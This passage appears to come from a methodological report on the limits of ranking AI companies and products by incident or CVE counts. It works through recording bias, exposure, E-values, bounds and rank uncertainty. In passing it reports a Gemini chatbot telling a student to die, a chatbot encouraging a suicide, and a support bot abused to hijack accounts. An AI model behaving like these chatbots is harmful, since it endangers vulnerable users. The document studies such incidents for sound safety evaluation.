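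The evidence on whether searching depletes vulnerabilities is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Eric Rescorla that found no clear depletion in mature software, and a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. They see no sign of depletion in the 2026 records, where severe flaws from a decade or more ago became much more common. Even a clear decline in new findings would be ambiguous, because the searchers might only have reached the limit of their method. In Pillow, BugStone-E2E's second run added about 32 findings on average and its third about 18, although it could not detect 16 of the 21 known flaws.

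If Spring is right, fixing another hundred flaws in a product barely changes how many remain. He recommends distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, so a buyer should compare products on those points rather than on the number of known flaws. If he is wrong and flaws eventually run out, a long decline in discoveries despite steady searching is a good sign, and a product with many old records could be safer than one that nobody has examined.

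On either view, comparing the estimated totals for two products is fair only if the search method works equally well on both. BugStone-E2E found 55% of the known flaws in wolfSSL but 19% of those in Pillow. At those rates, finding 100 real flaws in each of two products would imply a total of about 180 in one and more than 500 in the other. An evaluator could measure the rates by running the tool on an old version of each product, as Wu and colleagues did, but undisclosed flaws may be harder to find than the ones in the test.

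## What a ranking by incident count can support

Anyone can download the AIID and sort companies by their number of incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* did this for the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024, counting each one under the organisation that deployed the AI system. These are the top seven rows, with the products that the paper associates with each company:

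| Deployer | Incidents | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 39 | Self-driving cars |
| Facebook | 36 | Social media |
| Google | 28 | Search engine |
| Unknown | 23 | – |
| Amazon | 21 | Online shopping |
| OpenAI | 20 | AI models |
| Cruise | 12 | Self-driving cars |

The paper used these figures to show which industries and countries the database covers poorly, not to rank companies by safety. But a buyer or journalist could easily read the table as a list of the most dangerous AI companies.

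### What the ranking mixes together

A fatal crash and a badly moderated post each add one to a company's incident count. Even within one company, incidents that count equally can involve very different harms. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

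The companies had also been operating for different lengths of time. Tesla was warning investors about unsafe use of its systems by February 2016, while OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If most of OpenAI's 20 incidents came after that release, it averaged about one a month, compared with about 0.4 for Tesla since early 2016. Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, so it had little chance to add to its total after that.

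Exposure varies even more. Cruise recalled the software of its whole fleet of 950 vehicles after its October 2023 accident. At Cruise's rate of 12 incidents per 950 vehicles, Tesla's incident count would correspond to a fleet of about 3,100, but Tesla had sold millions. The number of vehicles is a poor measure of exposure, because a robotaxi spends more of the day on the road and has no human driver to correct it. Neither vehicles nor miles apply to Facebook, so no common unit covers the whole table.

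The ranking also depends on who counts as the deployer. If four of the 23 incidents with an unknown deployer belonged to Facebook, Facebook would overtake Tesla. The AIID sometimes lists attackers as deployers too, as it did with the hackers who used Meta's support bot to take over Instagram accounts. Four named people had submitted about half of all the incidents, so the order partly reflects what they happened to read.

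By September 2026, OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, according to data that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled from three databases. This put it ahead of Tesla, Facebook's parent Meta, and Amazon. The new order doesn't show that Tesla became safer, because it could reflect the growth of chatbots, the additional databases or a different rule for assigning incidents to companies.

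### Which companies the data over-represent

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases depend on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents in their main analysis. That share partly reflects the sample, which is limited to companies with US securities filings and so leaves out OpenAI, TikTok and Anthropic.

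Incidents are also easier to attribute to a company when the records name it. Misuse by malicious actors made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, but only 8% of those they matched to filings. One reason is that for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records named no company that provided or deployed the AI. If a scammer clones someone's voice, the victim rarely learns which program the scammer used, so the incident isn't counted against the program's maker. After a car crash, by contrast, the badge on the car identifies its maker. A ranking of companies will therefore tend to favour those whose products are hard to identify after an incident.

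### Claims and the conditions they need

Whether a count is good evidence depends on the claim:

| Claim | Can a count support it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| This system has failed in this way | Yes | Someone has checked what happened and which system was involved |
| At least this many harmful events occurred | Yes | The entries are genuine, with no duplicates, hazards or laboratory tests |
| This new type of failure needs investigation | Yes | At least one case is credible and described in enough detail |
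| This system is causing more harm than before | Sometimes | The definition and the recording probability stayed the same |
| This system is more dangerous per use than before | Not alone | The analyst also knows how exposure changed |
| A is safer than B | Not alone | The analyst knows both exposures and roughly how the recording probabilities compare |
| The harm rate is 2 per million uses | Not alone | The analyst knows the exposure and the recording probability |
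| No incidents, so the system is safe | No | Only very heavy use and a high recording probability would make this reasonable |

The first three claims are useful even though they make no comparisons. One well-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a suicide is enough reason to examine how that chatbot handles such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded total as a minimum that any estimate of harm must exceed. However, this minimum is only as reliable as the entries it counts, as the doubtful AIID total for chatbots and self-harm showed.

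A ranking may lead readers to conclude that A is safer than B, but that claim requires more outside information than any other. A reporting odds ratio, which leaves out the overall level of danger, can't replace that information, and neither can a comparison of CVE records such as the one between OpenClaw and LangChain. An audit could provide it, but most evaluators won't have one. They can still calculate how wrong their assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion about which system is safer.

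### The reversal test

In the running example, B's recorded rate is 1.67 times A's (1.0 against 0.6 per million uses). To get the true ratio, we would divide by the difference in recording:

true ratio = 1.67 ÷ (B's recording probability / A's recording probability)

If B's incidents are 1.67 times as likely as A's to enter the database, the true ratio of B's incidents to A's is 1 and the systems are equally dangerous. If they are three times as likely, the true ratio is 0.56 and A is more dangerous. The claim that B is more dangerous therefore fails once B's incidents are at least 1.67 times as likely to be recorded, a threshold we can call the reversal value.

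VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general version that also covers false entries, such as a crash that an editor blames on driver assistance when it was off. To explain away an observed ratio of 1.67, either real harms or false ones must be at least 1.67 times as likely to produce a record for B. Checking the entries removes the false ones, so only uneven recording of real harms could then explain the ratio away.

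Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only which system gets more attention. In the example, A's harms are three times as likely as B's to enter the database, so correcting for this raises the ratio of B's rate to A's from 1.67 to 5. An evaluator who knew only that journalists watched A more closely could rule out unequal recording as the reason B looked worse. But if the system with the higher rate also gets more attention, the evaluator has to judge whether that attention could explain the whole gap.

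The test also works for trends. In the chatbot estimates, entries rose sixfold and exposure threefold, so the recorded rate doubled and the reversal value is 2. Entries per bad response rose about 3.6 times, which is more than 2, so the estimated rate of bad responses fell even though the recorded rate doubled.

Allowing for chance makes the conclusion more fragile. The simple 95% interval for B's rate relative to A's runs from 1.005 to 2.8, so the lower limit would fall to 1 if B's incidents were just half a percent more likely to be recorded than A's. VanderWeele and Li found a similar contrast in a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, which linked low social support to depression during pregnancy with an odds ratio of 1.51 and an interval from 1.03 to 2.22. Depressed women might have described the same support less favourably. This would have to raise their odds of reporting low support by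 a factor of 1.51 to explain the whole association, but a factor of only 1.03 would make the interval include 1.

### The E-value answers a different question

Epidemiologists often report an E-value, which looks similar to the reversal value but concerns confounding. Confounding occurs when the groups being compared differ in some other way that affects the outcome. B's harm rate might be higher because more of its users are vulnerable teenagers, for example. For an observed ratio RR:

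E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)] = 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) = 2.72

A confounder would have to be linked this strongly to both the choice of system and the harm. Suppose all of B's uses involve teenagers, compared with 37% of A's (a ratio of 2.72), and that on either system a use by a teenager is 2.72 times as likely to end in harm as a use by an adult. If the rate of harm among adults is 1, B's average rate is 2.72 and A's is 0.37 × 2.72 + 0.63 × 1 = 1.63. B's rate is then 1.67 times A's, even though the systems are equally safe for any given user.

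The E-value is larger than the reversal value because a confounder must be associated with both the exposure and the outcome, while unequal recording changes the count directly. VanderWeele and Li point out that an observed ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, yet a 1.1-fold difference in recording would explain it. Srivastava and Sah suggest using the E-value in studies of AI incident databases. It is a reasonable check for confounding, but an evaluator who used it to judge the effect of visibility would greatly overestimate how robust the result is.

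The two problems can also combine, even if neither would look alarming by itself. If B's harms are 1.3 times as likely to enter the database and its riskier users raise its harm rate by a factor of 1.28, the two effects together produce the full 1.67.

### Bounds and overlapping ranges

An evaluator can calculate Manski's bounds for each system separately instead of testing one conclusion. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces its formal study to a 1989 paper by Manski, though statisticians had worked on related problems since the 1950s.

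If the entries are genuine, a system's recorded rate is the lowest its harm rate could be, ignoring chance. The highest is the recorded rate divided by the lowest plausible recording probability. For A and B, in harms per million uses:

| Largest share of harms that could be missing | A's range | B's range | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 30% | 0.6–0.86 | 1.0–1.43 | No |
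| 50% | 0.6–1.2 | 1.0–2.0 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.6–6.0 | 1.0–10 | Yes |

The ranges start to overlap when 40% of A's harms could be missing, because A's true rate could then be 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 per million uses, which equals B's recorded rate. B's missing harms don't affect this threshold, since they could only raise B's rate. Uncertainty about the number of uses lowers the threshold. If A had between 80 and 120 million uses and B between 15 and 25 million, A's recorded rate could be as high as 0.75 per million and B's as low as 0.8, so the ranges would overlap if about 6% of A's harms could be missing.

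Overlapping ranges don't always prevent a ranking. Each range covers every recording probability down to the minimum for its system, regardless of the other system's probability. If the evaluator has good reason to think the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.5, the true ratio must be between 1.1 and 2.5. Chance aside, B is then worse even if 90% of both systems' harms are missing from the records. A limit on how much the recording probabilities differ is therefore more useful for ranking the systems than a limit on the total number of missing cases.

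Bounds can also correct a misleading impression of severity. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) notes that if deaths were counted accurately but many infections were missed, deaths per reported infection would be an upper bound on the true fatality rate. Similarly, if the AIID includes nearly every death involving a product but few of its minor failures, the share of the product's entries that involve a death is an upper bound on the share of its incidents that do.

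Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges won't narrow with more data of the same kind. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of AI agents failing or being attacked, and judged that the agent itself had acted in 380 of them. Real harm occurred in 33% of those 380. But the agent's role was debatable in 113 of the 487 records, and settling all of these one way or the other would put the share anywhere from 27% to 42%. Adding more records with equally ambiguous descriptions would leave the same problem.

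### How unstable the ranks are

Even with identical exposure and perfect recording, chance could easily reorder the companies in the AIID ranking. Suppose each company's recorded count were its true long-run average, and we could observe many more periods like the first. By a normal approximation, Facebook would have more incidents than Tesla in about 34% of them, and OpenAI more than Amazon in about 41%. All six companies would keep the same order in at most about a fifth.

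*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents a more careful way to find which ranks are consistent with the data. It starts by comparing two counts at a time. If Tesla and Facebook had the same expected count, each of their 75 incidents would be equally likely to belong to either. The chance of Tesla getting 39 or more would then be 41%, so its lead of 39 to 36 is no evidence that the expected counts differ.

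| Companies compared | Counts | Chance that the first gets at least its count if the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and Facebook | 39, 36 | 41% |
| Tesla and Google | 39, 28 | 11% |
| Tesla and OpenAI | 39, 20 | 0.9% |
| Google and Cruise | 28, 12 | 0.8% |
| Facebook and Cruise | 36, 12 | 0.04% |
| Tesla and Cruise | 39, 12 | 0.01% |

Six companies make 15 pairs, and either member of a pair could be higher, so there are 30 comparisons. To keep the overall chance of a false claim below 5%, each comparison has to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 30, or 0.17%. Only the last two do. With 95% confidence, Tesla and Facebook could each have any rank from first to fifth, and Cruise any from third to sixth. Google, Amazon and OpenAI could each have any rank.

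The calculation assumes that incidents occur independently. If they cluster as much as they did in the deepfake analysis, none of the gaps passes the threshold, and any of the six companies could have any rank. Including the companies with fewer than 12 incidents would require more comparisons and a stricter threshold.

The method can give precise answers when the differences are large enough. In a survey of 234 people in Greater Melbourne, Bazylik and colleagues could narrow the Green Party's rank to fourth place alone. They warn against the common shortcut of resampling the data many times and reporting the resulting range of ranks, because that range is too narrow when several counts are nearly equal, as they are here. *csranks* (2024) describes free software that does the calculation correctly.

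We would need about 32 times as many incidents in the same proportions, or roughly 1,250 for Tesla and 1,150 for Facebook, to distinguish the two companies' counts at the usual 95% confidence level. Even then, we would know only that the AIID recorded incidents involving Tesla more often, not that Tesla's products were more dangerous.

### The case for publishing rankings anyway

Raw incident counts are public and cost almost nothing to compile, so a regulator or a newspaper can use them without waiting for companies to share figures on use. If Tesla thinks the ranking is unfair because its cars drive so many miles, it can publish the number of miles driven with its software on. On this view, even a crude ranking is worthwhile because it gives companies a reason to release the data needed for a better one.

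There is some evidence that publicity makes companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another study they cite, AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those gaps. Their own examples include Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot after outside pressure.

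In both of these examples, a company would find it hard to look better by keeping quiet, because the mine operators had to publish their records and the auditors measured the companies' systems themselves. But a ranking by incident count is based on news stories, so a company that discourages complaints or withholds details from reporters may move down the list of offenders without preventing any harm.

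A ranking can also penalise companies that invite scrutiny. Kumar and colleagues warn that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry, and that its counts don't support ranking vendors. More than half of its records, 285 of 487, come from researchers' demonstrations or from flaws that someone reported responsibly. Those 285 records include only five of the registry's 184 cases of real harm, so counting only harmful cases would remove most of this penalty. Suppose one vendor welcomes researchers and has 20 harmless reports of this kind and one harmful incident, while another refuses to work with them and has five harmful incidents. The first would have about four times as many records but a fifth as many harmful incidents. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, but anyone can check these totals against the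 registry.

Direct evidence that rankings make people hide failures is thin. The Communications of the ACM column mentioned earlier relies mainly on its author's experience running workshops for programmers. One developer there spent half an hour studying a flaw in Tomcat, a widely used web server, and then said that finding it would have required someone to set aside assigned work, persuade colleagues that the problem was real and convince managers to pay for a new release. The developer couldn't imagine anyone at their own company doing that. The story suggests that looking for flaws is already hard to justify at work, and that it would be harder if a ranking counted each discovery against the company, but it doesn't show how much harder.

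There is better evidence that pressure can make disclosures less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research that found companies that disclosed a risk of attack were more likely to be attacked later. The link weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

The objection about punishing disclosure is stronger for CVE records than for the AIID. Companies report fewer than 2% of AI incidents, so a ranking based on the AIID has few voluntary reports to discourage. Software vendors publish many of the CVE records about their own products, and a ranking by CVE count would give them a clear reason to stop. A newspaper that publishes an AIID ranking therefore mainly risks misleading its readers, while a buyer who ranks software by CVE count also risks discouraging vendors from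 publishing information that later buyers need.

### A reporting template

Anyone who publishes a comparison can avoid most of these problems by filling in six lines. The table does this for the running example and for the top two companies in the AIID ranking:

| Item | Systems A and B | Tesla and Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: what counts as one incident, and whose is it? | One harmful event, counted under the system that caused it | One AIID entry up to 5 May 2024, counted under the deployer |
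| Exposure | 100 million and 20 million uses | No common unit |
| Recording assumptions | Probabilities differ by a factor of at most 3, in either direction | Unknown |
| Range for the ratio of harm rates | 0.56 to 5.0, or about 0.3 to 10 with chance and clustering | None |
| Reversal value | 1.67 | None for harm rates; the raw counts differ by a factor of 1.08 |
| Verdict | Cannot be ranked | Cannot be ranked |

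The verdict on A and B depends on the recording assumptions. The audit described earlier narrowed the range to 1.6 to 16, so with its results the last line would read "B is worse". An audit would not help compare Tesla and Facebook until someone chose a type of harm that both companies' products could cause and a unit of use that applied to both.

The last line has to allow "cannot be ranked" as an answer, or people will feel obliged to put some system first. Mengesha and colleagues include a similar option in their method. They prefer direct measurements of harm and exposure, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert judgment. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. They regard this as a finding because it shows which data are missing. An evaluator who reports that two systems cannot be ranked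 should therefore also name the figure needed to rank them, such as the number of uses or the share of a sample of known harms that reached the database.
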